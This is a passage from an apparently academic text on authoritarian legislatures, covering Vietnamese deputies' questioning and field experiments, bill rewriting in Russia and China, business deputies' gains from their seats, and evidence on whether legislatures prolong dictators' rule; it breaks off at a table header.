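A famous speech such as Thuyet's can't show whether deputies usually speak for voters, their provinces or somebody in the leadership, because it would have sounded much the same in each case. Over about a decade, the political scientist Edmund Malesky and several colleagues studied almost all of Vietnam's deputies to find out. They started with transcripts of query sessions, then ran three field experiments on the Assembly.

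Their work depends on distinguishing responsiveness from accountability. Deputies are responsive if they act on what their constituents say they want, and accountable if the constituents can punish them for ignoring it. A deputy can be responsive without being accountable, for example out of public spirit or because the Party rewards deputies who pass on complaints.

If legislatures buy off outsiders, we would expect some deputies to speak for people outside the leadership. If legislatures bring the ruler information, we would expect deputies to report what their constituents think, at least where the ruler's potential opponents can't hear. Schuler's display theory predicts the least advocacy for constituents, because it implies that deputies will avoid visible disagreement unless the Party wants a minister to take the blame.

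### Who questions ministers

Malesky and Schuler collected the transcripts of four query sessions from the Assembly elected in 2007. Only 162 of the 493 deputies asked questions, putting 776 to 13 ministers. Danh Ut, one of the most active deputies, asked 20 questions, and 60% of them were critical. The 67% of deputies who asked none are the kind Vietnamese call "nodding deputies". In the British House of Commons, where members have far more opportunities to ask, 36% asked no oral question in the 1988–89 session.

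A question counted as critical if it passed negative judgement on a minister, a ministry or the whole government. Le Nhu Tien, for example, told the planning minister that the state had finished only 20% of the 13,474 projects in its budget, and that the rest were causing waste and debt. By this standard, 31% of the questions were critical. About 20% mentioned voters or constituents, and 17% raised an issue that mattered to the deputy's own province.

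The table gives Malesky and Schuler's estimates for otherwise similar deputies of each type. A deputy who never spoke counts as having asked 0% critical questions.

| Type of deputy | Deputies | Questions per deputy | Critical (%) | Mentioning constituents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local nominee, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26 | 19 |
| Local nominee, part-time | 273 | 0.75 | 10 | 5 |
| Central nominee, full-time | 73 | 0.94 | 9 | 11 |
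| Central nominee, part-time | 80 | 0.87 | 10 | 7 |

Full-time local deputies asked about three times as many questions as the others and were nearly three times as critical. They live in their provinces, run the offices that take petitions, and depend less on Hanoi for their next job. Central nominees spoke less often than local ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Malesky and Schuler compared deputies with similar careers. Among part-time deputies, it made little difference who had nominated them. A local nomination therefore seems to matter mainly when the deputy also has the time and the duty to deal with constituents.

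Full-time local deputies clearly spoke more often than other deputies, but the evidence that they were more critical is weaker. When Malesky and Schuler excluded deputies who never spoke, the estimated effect of being a full-time local deputy on the share of critical questions fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Full-time local deputies who spoke may therefore not have been much more critical than other deputies who spoke.

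It is also unclear whom these deputies spoke for. Provincial Party committees control the commissions that nominate them, so a deputy who raises a provincial problem may be speaking for the province's officials. Local officials and representatives of the Fatherland Front were the most likely to raise local issues. Entrepreneurs and lawyers often criticised ministers but seldom on behalf of constituents, perhaps because they were thinking of their professions.

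Deputies from contested districts asked a larger share of critical questions, though they didn't ask more questions overall. For every ten extra percentage points of the vote a deputy had won in 2007, the share of critical questions was about three points lower. These deputies may have feared losing the next election, or provinces that took the election seriously may have nominated more capable people. Malesky and Schuler also asked four journalists who covered the Assembly to rate how harsh each question was, and found no clear relationship between harshness and the size of a deputy's victory. Deputies in close races may have made many mild criticisms for voters to hear while avoiding dangerous ones.

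Deputies from provinces that depended on transfers from the central budget were also less critical than those from provinces that could fund themselves. Voters showed the same pattern in 2007, when all 12 central nominees who lost ran in provinces that paid more into the national budget than they received.

None of this threatened the leadership's control of votes. In 2008 the government proposed merging the province of Ha Tay into Hanoi, and many deputies strongly criticised the plan as inefficient. The leadership called on the majority of deputies, who had stayed silent, and they passed the plan.

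### Publishing deputies' records

Query sessions were already televised, but a viewer could easily miss what the deputies from a particular province had asked, or that they had asked nothing. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested what happened when this became easy to look up. They worked with VietnamNet, the country's most prominent online newspaper, which opened a column about the Assembly. Of the 463 deputies in the experiment, 144 were randomly chosen to have individual pages and the rest had none. The pages included transcripts and a scorecard, and VietnamNet updated them throughout the Assembly's sixth session.

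The deputies knew about the pages. An earlier draft, *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran 2011), describes how a reporter visited each of the 144 deputies with an official letter. The letter said the site would assess how much they took part in query sessions and how well they represented their provinces. The column received more than 1.3 million page views during the session.

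In a democracy, publicity of this kind might encourage legislators to work harder. In a pilot analysis of a similar experiment in Uganda, members with published scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. But the economist Andrea Prat had shown that publicity can make advisers conform. A company's directors may criticise its chief executive more frankly when the shareholders aren't listening, and Malesky and colleagues thought deputies might behave the same way towards the Party.

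On average, the pages had no effect on what deputies did, but the effect varied with how many people in a deputy's province were online. According to the 2011 draft, each additional internet subscription per 100 residents was associated with 0.18 fewer questions from a deputy with a page and a 1.9% drop in the share of questions that were critical. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight subscriptions per 100 residents, deputies with pages asked roughly one fewer question than deputies without them and criticised ministers over 12% less.

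One question is a lot, since the average deputy in the earlier study had asked fewer than two over four sessions. The estimate probably depends heavily on a few talkative deputies. Malesky and colleagues assigned the pages at random but could not randomize internet use. They controlled for wealth, population, the quality of local government and dependence on transfers, and found similar results when they replaced internet subscriptions with urban population or college enrolment. But all three measures are highest in the big cities, where deputies may have had other reasons to be careful.

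The deputies with pages were also about 10% less likely than those without to win another term at the next election, in 2011. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages. Officials had renominated fewer of these deputies or placed them in districts that were harder to win.

This result has no simple explanation, because the pages had not changed the average deputy's behaviour. If officials wanted silence, they would have had little reason to punish deputies in the big cities, who seem to have become quieter. Perhaps officials objected to the attention itself, or to a few deputies who kept criticising despite it. But the election result doesn't depend on comparing cities with the countryside, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Vietnamese deputies answer mainly to voters.

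The experiment can't show what would happen if nobody could watch the query sessions. In a 2009 United Nations Development Programme survey, 60% of Vietnamese said they had seen some of the sessions, and another 24% said they had watched them in full. Malesky and colleagues therefore measured the effect of adding a permanent written record to a broadcast that most people already knew. The World Bank later published a comment on the experiment whose title, *Sunshine Works* (Anderson 2013), clearly signals disagreement.

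### Telling deputies what people think

Deputies may also fail to speak for constituents because they don't know what constituents want. Todd, Malesky and colleagues (2021), in *Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes*, tried to inform deputies of constituents' views before a debate in 2018. They had planned to use the debate on the Labour Code, over which workers and employers disagreed sharply, but the Assembly kept postponing it because it was sensitive, so they switched to amendments to the Law on Education.

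The experiment covered 470 deputies and left out the most senior leaders. Three weeks before the session, 143 deputies received a one-page summary of what citizens in their province thought about schools, and 146 received one about the views of local firms. The remaining 181 received neither. All the deputies had the Party's goals for the law from the Assembly's library. The opinions came from two large annual surveys. Many respondents were unhappy with the quality of education, according to *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in the Vietnamese National Assembly*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that supported the project.

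After the session began, the library asked deputies whether they were ready to debate the law. Among those who had received no survey results, 48% said they were, compared with 71% of those who had seen citizens' views and 58% of those who had seen firms' views. The differences in who spoke on the law were smaller. According to the transcripts, about 41% of deputies without survey results spoke, compared with 51% of those with citizens' views and 46% of those with firms' views. Only the differences for citizens' views were large enough to suggest a real effect, and the one for speaking was borderline.

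Much of the difference in preparation may have come from deputies feeling watched. The same questionnaire asked about two farming laws that the summaries didn't mention. In *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes* (Malesky, Todd and colleagues 2019), a draft of the article, deputies who had received either summary also said they were better prepared on those laws, by about 14 percentage points. Subtracting those 14 points leaves an effect of about nine points for citizens' views. Usable answers were missing for more than a third of the deputies.

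The evidence on what deputies said is mixed. Of those who had read citizens' views, 9% mentioned their own province, against 3% of those without survey results. They also talked more about subjects in the summaries, such as school fees and the quality of training. But there was no detectable effect on how often they mentioned the specific articles of the law that the summaries covered. The deputies may have gained confidence to speak without using much of what they had read.

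Most of the extra speaking came in a televised query session with the education minister, where deputies given citizens' views were seven percentage points more likely to speak. The overall effect on speaking also seemed to grow, from about eight points to 27, when more deputies from the same province had the same information. This would make sense if deputies felt safer making a complaint that colleagues could support. However, Malesky and colleagues had not predicted the pattern, and the next experiment didn't reproduce it.

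Firms' views may have had no clear effect because businesses have better ways of reaching officials than a deputy's speech, so the result doesn't show that the regime ignores businesses.

The experiment also showed how hard it is for an ordinary Vietnamese citizen to brief a deputy. Only the 69 full-time local deputies had public contact details, and a full-time assistant needed several weeks to find addresses for the other 401. Officials warned that deputies would be reluctant to open letters from unofficial senders, so the researchers sent the summaries through a government-funded university. The results therefore show how deputies respond to information that rarely reaches them in this form.

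### Reminders of voters and of the Party

The education experiment could not show whether deputies responded to citizens' views because they cared about the public or because they thought the Party wanted them to. In *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) used the postponed Labour Code debate, held in May 2019, to compare the two motives.

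The researchers again sent some deputies the views of citizens and others the views of firms. Citizens and firms disagreed most about a proposal to make workers give notice before they quit, which 16% of citizens and 40% of firms supported. The researchers left out questions about trade unions because the topic was too sensitive.

This time the summaries came with one of two covering letters. One reminded deputies that voters follow the Assembly's debates and that elections were becoming more competitive. The other said that the Party and the Assembly wanted laws to take account of public opinion, and cited a 2012 resolution on the subject. Eighty deputies received citizens' views with the election letter, and 72 received them with the Party letter. Another 160 received firms' views with one of the two letters, and 158 received only the Assembly's own research.

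Of the deputies who received citizens' views and the election letter, 53% spoke on the Labour Code, compared with 41% of those without survey results and no more than 45% of any other group. After statistical adjustments, receiving both made deputies 15.2 percentage points more likely to speak. Citizens' views with the Party letter made them only 5.1 points more likely to speak, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deputies who received citizens' views and the election letter were also 12.7 points more likely to criticise the amendments. The final law was 8.2 points more likely to reflect their suggestions, though this doesn't prove they were the cause.

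Malesky and colleagues' figures don't support their firm conclusion that the election reminder was entirely responsible for the deputies' response to citizens' views. About 42 of the 80 deputies who received the election letter spoke, compared with 32 of the 72 who received the Party letter. Six more speakers in the Party-letter group would have erased the difference, and Malesky and colleagues don't report a direct test of it. When they combined the deputies who had received citizens' views with those who had received firms' views, the election letter raised the share who spoke by 8.4 points and the Party letter by 6.9, and neither effect was statistically significant.

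The Party letter may also have been a weak reminder. If Vietnamese deputies already had the Party's expectations in mind, a letter about them would change little, however much the deputies cared about the Party's opinion. The election was two years away and easier to forget, so a reminder of it may have had more effect.

The election letter worked mainly on deputies with safe seats, although a fear of losing should have made it most effective in contested districts. Among deputies who had won comfortably, receiving citizens' views with the election letter raised the share who spoke from 35% to 57%. In contested seats, the share rose only from 48% to 52%. The effect was also about four times as large among central nominees as among local ones.

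Malesky and colleagues suggest that these deputies wanted a landslide because the leadership looks at vote shares when deciding promotions. Vietnamese newspapers publish the figures, and an official once made a newspaper correct a misprint giving him 68.32% of the vote instead of 86.32%. If so, deputies pay attention to voters largely because leaders in Hanoi consider their vote shares. But deputies in contested seats were already speaking more, so they may have learned nothing new from a letter about elections. Malesky and colleagues recognise this, and they thought of the promotion theory only after designing the experiment.

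One result from 2010 held up well. On the Labour Code, 75% of full-time local deputies spoke, compared with 39% of the rest.

### What the four studies imply for the theories

The publicity experiment is the best evidence against the view that deputies answer directly to voters. When voters could easily see what their deputies were doing, voters did not react, but the officials who control nominations did. The Labour Code experiment suggests that elections still influence deputies, though perhaps through those officials.

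Malesky and Schuler interpreted their findings as support for co-optation, because the most independent deputies were the most outspoken. Business people, southerners and the few deputies from outside the Party asked more questions than others. But 91% of the deputies were Party members, and many who raised local problems held office in the provinces. If the Assembly co-opts anybody, it mostly co-opts people who already belong to the system. Deputies from richer provinces were also outspoken, which looks at least as much like power-sharing, since those provinces' taxes support the central budget and their leaders may be harder to ignore. None of the four studies tested whether the Assembly helps such provinces make the central government keep a bargain.

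The experiments give more support to the information theory, because deputies who knew what citizens wanted were more willing to speak. The theory also explains why citizens' views might have had more effect than those of firms, since citizens are the ones who protest. Yet the researchers had to supply the information, which they took from surveys already reported to the Assembly every year. A regime that relied on deputies to collect grievances would also presumably make their addresses easier to find. Deputies seem to have had a narrower role, applying what the public wanted to particular clauses while the law could still be changed.

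Where deputies chose to speak is the best evidence for separating the information theory from the display theory. In the Labour Code debate, deputies gave 87% of their speeches in closed group meetings, whose transcripts the Assembly doesn't publish. Speeches that the public can't hear do nothing to display unity or to shift blame onto a minister. Schuler could reply that the leadership learns little from these speeches that it couldn't learn from internal polls, and that the public sessions are still the Assembly's main purpose. Schuler may be right about the purpose, but the display theory then leaves out most of the speeches deputies gave on one of the most contentious bills of the period.

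The display theory explains the publicity experiment better than the information theory does. If leaders mainly wanted information, a quieter chamber would hurt them, and they would have had reason to protect deputies from the consequences of publicity. Instead, officials seem to have made those consequences worse. This result doesn't rule out the information theory, because leaders could value frank advice and still fear its effect on an audience. The result also fits poorly with Schuler's account of televised questions. If the Party wants deputies to direct public anger at ministers, a website that publicises their attacks should be useful to it.

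Two other episodes show that public criticism can go further than a simple display theory would allow. The deputies who had read citizens' views in 2018 became more vocal on camera about education, a subject that Schuler's own index had rated as fairly tightly controlled by the Party. In June 2009, deputies pressed a deputy prime minister on why there had been no open discussion of the decision to let a Chinese company mine bauxite, which the war hero General Vo Nguyen Giap had already publicly protested. Schuler could still count this as blame-shifting, since the deputies were questioning the government, but it came close to policy towards China, where he would expect them to be most careful.

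The leadership seems more worried about deputies organising than about them complaining. In 2010 it rejected an attempt to form a caucus of business people. Deputies from each province used to meet on their own before debates to agree on a position, but in 2018 the Assembly's Standing Committee began to combine most provincial delegations into groups of three or four. Deputies from Tra Vinh, in the Mekong Delta, had to meet with those from Nghe An, far to the north. The Assembly's office said the groups would encourage fresh conversations, while sceptical analysts thought the aim was to weaken provincial leaders.

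The leadership can also change how outspoken the Assembly is by changing who sits in it. Having more full-time local deputies should lead to more questions, while elections that are safer for candidates should make those questions milder. Officials have recently moved in both directions. They plan to increase the share of full-time deputies, and almost no central nominee lost in the 2026 election.

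## What members gain, changes in law or private profit

If a legislative seat brings changes in the law, the ruler may be sharing some power with whoever obtains them. A seat that brings only private profit is closer to a pure spoils transfer, like the merchant's import licence. Political scientists have looked for changes in the law mainly by comparing bills with the laws they became, and for profit by comparing firms that have someone in the legislature with firms that don't.

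### How much bills change

Many authoritarian legislatures amend bills rather than passing them unchanged. Across 5,271 bills submitted by a president or government, the parliaments of Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan changed the text of each bill by 43.2% on average. That average includes Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, whose politics have often been far more competitive than Russia's.

Budgets change too. Noble (2018), in *New research shows even authoritarian regimes struggle to pass laws*, cites data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on 33 undemocratic states. Around three-quarters of those that supplied data reported that spending figures changed while the budget was in parliament.

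For his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'*, the political scientist Ben Noble (2015) compared the first and final texts of 1,150 Russian executive bills that became law between 2003 and 2013. In the State Duma, the lower house, 89% of them grew longer. The median change in length was 19%, but a few bills grew so much that the average was 69%.

One of these bills began in June 2013 as two pages on fees for registering aircraft. By October it was a 65-page law with complex tax provisions. The speaker of Russia's upper house complained about how the bill had changed between readings, and she seemed to blame the Duma's deputies.

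Bills were rewritten more as Russia became more authoritarian and the Duma debated less, the opposite of what we would expect if deputies were responsible for the rewriting. The average change in length rose from around 30% in 2003 to around 85% in 2013. A few enormous bills account for much of this increase, but the median also rose, from about 14% in the Duma that sat until the end of 2003 to about 21% in the one elected in 2011.

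### Who rewrites Russian bills

Noble tested whether bills that deputies debated more also changed more. He measured debate by the length of the web page containing each bill's transcript, and change by the number of words that differed between the draft and the law. He also accounted for the draft's length and the number of days it took to become law. The table shows how much more a bill's text changed when debate or time was one standard deviation higher.

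| Period | Bills | More floor debate | More time before becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 313 | 27% more change | 19% more change |
| 2008–2013 | 837 | No clear effect | 44% more change |

In the earlier period, bills that deputies discussed at length changed more. In the later period, debate no longer predicted how much a bill changed, but the time it spent in the Duma still did. These bills were being changed in the Duma for reasons that had little to do with speeches on the floor.

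Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, argues that members of the executive were continuing their own disputes in the Duma. A government in a hurry may submit a bill before its ministries have agreed on the details. A minister who took no part in the cabinet's discussions may also learn of a harmful proposal only when it reaches parliament. The Duma's procedures then give the minister time to object and a formal stage at which to get the text changed. Deputies may simply approve what the two sides agree on.

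A bill on the prosecution of tax crimes shows how this can work. The government had rejected the proposal, but Putin sent it to the Duma himself. According to Williamson and Magaloni, the government learned from this that he supported the bill, then used its passage through parliament to delay and amend it, though it still became law.

In another case, deputies unexpectedly criticised a bill that the Finance Ministry had drafted on Putin's orders. The bill would have made one bank, Promsvyazbank, the main lender to the defence industry. Riddle's *Volodin's Duma Cabinet 2.0* attributes the resistance to the Defence Ministry and Rostec, a state corporation. Someone who heard only the deputies might have mistaken it for parliamentary oversight.

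The name on an amendment does not reliably show who wanted the change. A senior Duma committee official told Noble in 2013 that the government sometimes instructs committees to insert amendments under deputies' names. When the government wanted to remove parts of its own 2012 bill on military service, deputies formally sponsored every successful amendment at the second reading, when the Duma makes substantive changes. Gennadiy Gudkov, an opposition deputy, said that when a committee met to discuss a new police law, the amendments were already sorted into approved and rejected ones. The committee's chairman said that he had worked out with the Kremlin and the government which ones should pass.

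The labels can also hide legislators' influence. Noble cites research on the British parliament, where most substantive government amendments followed pressure from legislators. Something similar could happen in Russia, where deputies of the ruling party have sometimes attacked a government bill and promised to fix it before the second reading. Noble measures debate only on the floor, so if deputies bargained effectively in committee, their work would appear in his figures as extra time. He acknowledges that the statistics can't rule this out. His argument therefore depends heavily on the individual cases, which show that ministries do fight in the Duma but not how often they are behind an amendment.

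Some people in the Duma have influence of their own. Pertsev's *Volodin Against the Political Bloc* describes how the speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, obstructed a bill that Putin's administration wanted, which would have allowed elections without paper ballots. Volodin announced an amendment to keep paper ballots. But he is a senior figure in the regime, and an ordinary deputy could hardly have done the same.

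Even if ministries are behind most amendments, the Duma may still help members of the ruling coalition share power. In Boix and Svolik's account, a ruler's allies need a way to notice when he is cheating them, and a published bill lets a minister notice when a colleague is cheating. The government could delay and soften the tax-crimes bill Putin wanted but could not stop it, which suggests that this protection is weaker against the president. The procedure probably helps ministers enforce their agreements with each other more than their agreements with Putin.

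It also works only if bills move slowly enough for somebody to read them. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reports that since the invasion of Ukraine the Duma has voted almost unanimously on bills that matter to the government, and has passed war legislation at an unprecedented rate. In April 2023 a bill introducing electronic call-up papers went through in less than a day. A ministry with doubts about that bill would have had little more chance than a deputy to act on them.

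### Ministries and deputies in China

Chinese ministries often write the first draft of a law in their own field, and some use it to take authority from another agency. When the Finance Ministry drafted changes to the Budget Law, it deleted a provision that let the central bank manage the national treasury, which would in effect have given the ministry that job. Experts and legislators objected, and a later version restored the provision, as NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) recounts.

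The Anti-Monopoly Law of 2007 produced a bigger fight. The Commerce Ministry's 2004 draft covered every industry. State-owned companies and the agencies that regulated them then persuaded the cabinet to exempt regulated industries, and the ministry could not stop them. Once the bill reached the legislature, the ministry and its allies among competition lawyers reopened the question in the Standing Committee, in academic circles and in the press, and the final law did not include the exemption.

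Reversals like this one are common. For 45 cabinet bills that became law between 2008 and 2023, the authorities published one draft while the bill was with the cabinet and another once it was in the legislature. The legislature undid at least one cabinet-approved change in 40 of these bills, with 158 reversals in total. Reversals were most frequent in bills on health, safety and the environment, and tax bills had almost none. Because the cabinet published early drafts of only about half its bills, these figures may not hold for the more sensitive ones.

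The reversals suggest that the changes were more than proofreading, but they don't show that deputies were behind them. When the legislature revised the Environmental Protection Law, one of its own committees produced a weak draft that suited local governments and the economic planning agency. The Environment Ministry found out how much of its advice the committee had ignored only when the draft came out. The ministry publicly criticized the draft in detail, rallied experts and campaigners, and used the legislature's own procedures to get the bill strengthened before it passed in 2014.

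Ministries also work through individual deputies. In *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature* (2020), Lü, Liu and Li studied coalitions on education policy between 1983 and 2007 in the National People's Congress and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Government agencies that wanted a policy used deputies as proxies. The deputies formed a coalition, drafted a proposal and formally submitted it. The leadership still decided what to do, but the coalition showed how strongly some agencies wanted the policy.

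Officials may be behind some of deputies' proposals, which complicates the evidence that deputies bring the ruler information about the public. A proposal to spend more on village schools might come from parents, from an education official who wants a larger budget, or from both. Truex found that deputies' proposals tend to match opinion in their provinces, but this doesn't show where the proposals came from, because an agency could also have chosen a cause that was already popular.

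### What makes a Chinese bill change

Yang, Yu and Liu, in *Political Studies*, compared 133 bills with the laws that China enacted from them between 2008 and 2023. They used a version of minimum edit distance, which counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "the ministry may close the plant" to "the ministry must close the plant" takes one substitution. The method's main weakness is that it doesn't measure how important a change is, and that one word could matter more to the plant's owner than ten new pages of definitions.

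Bills changed more when the Party paid attention to their subject and when the public was worried about it, and less when the bureaucracy was more fragmented. In Yang and colleagues' example, the Food Safety Law, competition between agencies left the draft ambiguous. Public concern then made the agencies less insistent on their own interests and made agreement easier.

Other evidence from almost the same years points to different conclusions. Among 167 bills that China's legislature adopted between 2008 and 2022, the text changed more when more ministries and provinces took part at the legislative stage, and public opinion had no confirmed effect. The findings about the bureaucracy conflict less than they seem to if the two measures capture different things. Fragmented authority can lead to deadlock, while many agencies taking part may mean that they are bargaining. The findings about public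 opinion are harder to reconcile, and the disagreement matters because a legislature that responds to public worry fits the information theory, while one that responds only to ministries and provinces fits power-sharing better.

Comparing bills with laws also misses the disputes that keep a law from passing at all. NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight: Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018) introduces an article in which Truex found that 48% of Chinese laws missed the period set by the legislative plan, and about 12% took more than ten years. He explains the timing of laws by divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden surges of public attention. An agency that can stall a law for a decade has considerable influence over policy, even if it doesn't change the text.

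### What a seat in Beijing is worth to a company

China's legislature may give ministries a good deal of policy, but many of its members run businesses. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, identified more than 500 deputies who were company chief executives and estimated what a seat was worth to a company during the 2008–2012 congress.

Simply comparing companies with and without a deputy would probably exaggerate the benefit, because the Party is unlikely to give seats to the heads of failing firms. Truex therefore used entropy balancing, which weights the comparison companies so that as a group they resemble the companies with deputies. Suppose the companies with deputies had average assets of 10 billion yuan before the congress began, and the only two comparison companies had 4 billion and 12 billion. Giving the smaller company a weight of one-quarter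 and the larger one three-quarters produces an average of 10 billion. Truex did this for several financial characteristics at once.

He then looked at how the two groups changed over time. If the operating margin of the companies with deputies rose from 10% to 14%, for example, while that of the weighted comparison group rose from 10% to 10.5%, the estimated benefit of a seat would be 3.5 percentage points. (The operating margin is the share of sales revenue left after the costs of running the business.)

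Truex estimated that a seat in the chamber raised a company's operating margin by 3 to 4 percentage points and its returns by about 1.5 points in a given year. The position is part-time and the chamber has never voted down a bill, but for a company with sales of a billion yuan, the higher margin would be worth 30 to 40 million yuan a year.

Truex concluded from additional evidence that most of the gain came from a "reputation boost", and not necessarily from formal influence over policy. Banks, investors and customers find it hard to judge the political risks that a private company in China faces. If the Party has let the company's chief executive into the national congress, they may reasonably infer that the company is in good standing and likely to stay out of trouble, even if the deputy never changes a law or asks a minister for anything.

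This explanation suits a body that meets for about ten days a year, but it doesn't rule out favours. A tax inspector who goes easy on a company because its chief executive looks well connected is doing it a favour, even if nobody asked for one. When a company has a good name among officials, others may end up paying the taxes or losing the contracts, whereas a good name among investors costs the state very little.

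Matching companies on their finances can't remove two problems that would tend to inflate the estimated value of a seat. The Party may have chosen executives from companies it already intended to support, or from companies whose prospects looked better to insiders than their accounts suggested. The years after 2008 also included a huge government stimulus, which may have helped well-connected companies whether or not they had anyone in the congress.

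### Protection and access

Reputation among investors can't explain why business owners want seats in local congresses. China has nearly 2.8 million deputies in about 40,000 congresses, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People's Congresses?* (2025), and most of their seats wouldn't improve an owner's standing with a bank in Shanghai.

The political scientist Yue Hou argues in *The Private Sector in Public Office* (2019) that business owners in China seek legislative seats for protection. Private firms there often can't count on the courts to stop local officials from demanding bribes, improvised taxes and other informal payments. Hou concludes that a seat deters such demands. Her evidence comes from interviews, a national survey of entrepreneurs and experiments on how officials respond to requests. An official thinking of demanding money from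 a factory owner has to consider whom the owner knows and could complain to.

Hou describes the result as selective property rights, because the seat protects the person who holds it, not business owners in general. The seat is valuable only because officials continue to prey on everyone else, so a government that stopped them would also make its local congresses less attractive to entrepreneurs. Some of the protection may come from powerful friends the owners had before they won their seats.

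David Szakonyi, who studies business and politics in Russia, found a better way to separate the effect of a seat from the advantages a firm already had. In *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2018), he compared firms whose directors narrowly won elected office with firms whose directors narrowly lost. Luck decides much of a close race, so the two groups should be otherwise similar. Using data on 2,703 firms, he estimated that a win raised a firm's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over a term.

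Szakonyi attributes these gains to better access to officials, not to a better reputation with lenders, which is almost the reverse of what Truex found in China. The difference may be real, because a director with a seat in a Russian region can approach the officials who issue permits and contracts there, whereas a member of China's full congress is one of nearly 3,000 and spends most of the year at home. But the two studies also use different methods, and close races include only directors who had to fight for a seat, not those whose victory the authorities had arranged in advance. The most favoured firms could therefore gain more or less than Szakonyi estimates.

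### Who gets policy and who gets spoils

In both Russia and China, most of the people who get laws changed already run some part of the state. Ministries, regulators and state corporations have experts who can draft a clause and officials who will notice when a rival has altered one. Deputies seldom have this help. Williamson and Magaloni report that legislatures employed staff with policy expertise in just under a third of years of authoritarian rule between 1946 and 2010, counting each country's years separately, and that few had strong committees active in shaping policy. A deputy without staff who wants to amend a technical bill will probably need help from a ministry, which will have its own reasons for giving it.

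Business owners more often get private gains, and they get them individually. A factory owner whom officials leave alone has less reason to campaign for a law that would protect every factory. Like the Jordanian families who compete for a deputy's favours, owners with seats have something to lose by joining other owners. Some business groups have won changes in law, such as those to Argentina's law on financial institutions, but they lobbied the regime's officers from outside.

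Groups with large followings can sometimes win changes in policy as well. Mexico's long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party gave its national member confederations of peasants and workers seats in the legislature, and so a say in policy. Kuwait's Islamists won an end to co-education at the university. Higher profit margins for their leaders would not have satisfied their supporters. Ordinary deputies of the ruling party may get something between policy influence and private profit. In Russia's Duma, loyal deputies get support for their own bills as a reward.

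Private profit can be a more secure reward than policy. Williamson and Magaloni point out that a ruler can reverse a policy but can't reach money that an ally has put in a foreign bank. Giving away control of policy can also be more dangerous for the ruler, since an ally who runs the economy well may become more popular than the ruler. They add that some members of the elite may still care more about policy, because they have other ways to get rich but few other ways to change a law.

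Neither kind of reward amounts to power-sharing unless its recipients could punish the ruler for withdrawing it. China's business deputies seem unable to do so, since the Party decides whether they keep their seats. Russia's ministries are stronger, but mainly because they have staff and budgets and the ruler needs them to run the country. If the Duma closed, the Finance Ministry would lose a place to contest other ministries' bills, but it would still collect taxes.

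## Whether legislatures constrain rulers and prolong their rule

If legislatures restrain rulers or win over their opponents, dictators who have one should stay in power longer, face fewer coups and pose less risk to investors. Political scientists have tested these predictions using data on most of the world's dictatorships since 1946. They usually find that rulers with legislatures last longer, but disagree about whether the legislature is the reason.

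### How long rulers last

Gandhi and Przeworski found that rulers who allowed fewer parties in the legislature than they needed lost power sooner. They estimated how many parties each ruler needed using only their measures of the opposition's strength, then compared that with how many the ruler allowed in the last full year in power.

The main sample contains 354 rulers who had left office alive by 1996. The 79 with too few parties lasted 3.3 years on average, while those with enough or more lasted 8.4 years. The method explains part of this five-year gap, because a ruler with weak opponents needed no parties and so could not have too few. All 122 such rulers therefore fell into the longer-lasting group, and they might well have lasted longer anyway.

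It is fairer to compare rulers who faced similar opposition. The table gives their average years in power, with the number of rulers in brackets.

| Parties the ruler needed | Allowed none | Allowed one | Allowed two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 (47) | 10.1 (59) | 10.1 (16) |
| One | 3.6 (57) | 9.1 (32) | 8.8 (91) |
| Two or more | 1.9 (22) | – | 5.3 (29) |

In every row, rulers who allowed no parties lost power sooner than those who allowed them. The difference is largest in the middle row, where rulers who allowed no parties lasted less than four years and the others lasted about nine.

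Some of these rulers may have had no legislature because they fell so quickly. Suppose a general seizes power, closes parliament and plans an election for the third year, but a rival overthrows him in the second. The data would count him as a ruler without parties who didn't last, although he had no legislature because his reign was short. Gandhi and Przeworski's no-party group includes 260 country-years in which several parties existed but no legislature did. Most of these came soon after democracy ended or just before a legislature opened.

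It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to legislatures and how much to parties, because the study counts a legislature without parties as no legislature and counts a single party even if it has no legislature to sit in. Among rulers who had the number of parties they needed, those with a single party lasted longest, which the theory did not predict. Gandhi and Przeworski call this an open puzzle. They ruled out communism as the explanation because the results were similar without the communist leaders. They suggest that a single party may reach so far into society, even into stamp collectors' clubs, that it can fine-tune its concessions. It may also be better at coercion or at settling disputes within the elite.

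Boix and Svolik studied legislatures more directly, counting any independently elected legislative body. In their 2009 draft, which uses legislature data from 1950 to 1999, leaders with a legislature stayed in power for an average of 8.47 years, compared with 6.06 for leaders without one. After accounting for differences such as wealth and the type of dictatorship, they estimated that having a legislature reduced the risk of a coup to about one-eighth. The risk of revolt also seemed lower, but the data contained no more than 26 revolts.

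### Pepinsky's objection

An eightfold reduction would be remarkable for an institution that almost never defeats the ruler. *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (Pepinsky, 2013) gives a reason to doubt such results. Rulers choose their institutions in response to who has power and what people are fighting over, so a legislature may be "epiphenomenal", a by-product of these conditions with no effect of its own.

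A legislature could seem to prolong a ruler's time in power when it is only a by-product of a stable coalition. Suppose that 100 of 200 rulers have evenly matched allies, so nobody can safely cheat anybody else. The other 100 have fragile coalitions in which one faction is always tempted to attack the rest. Evenly matched allies usually want a legislature, and fragile coalitions usually don't create one. The legislatures in this example have no effect, but rulers who have one still tend to last longer because their allies are usually evenly matched.

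| Coalition | Legislature? | Rulers | Lost power within ten years |
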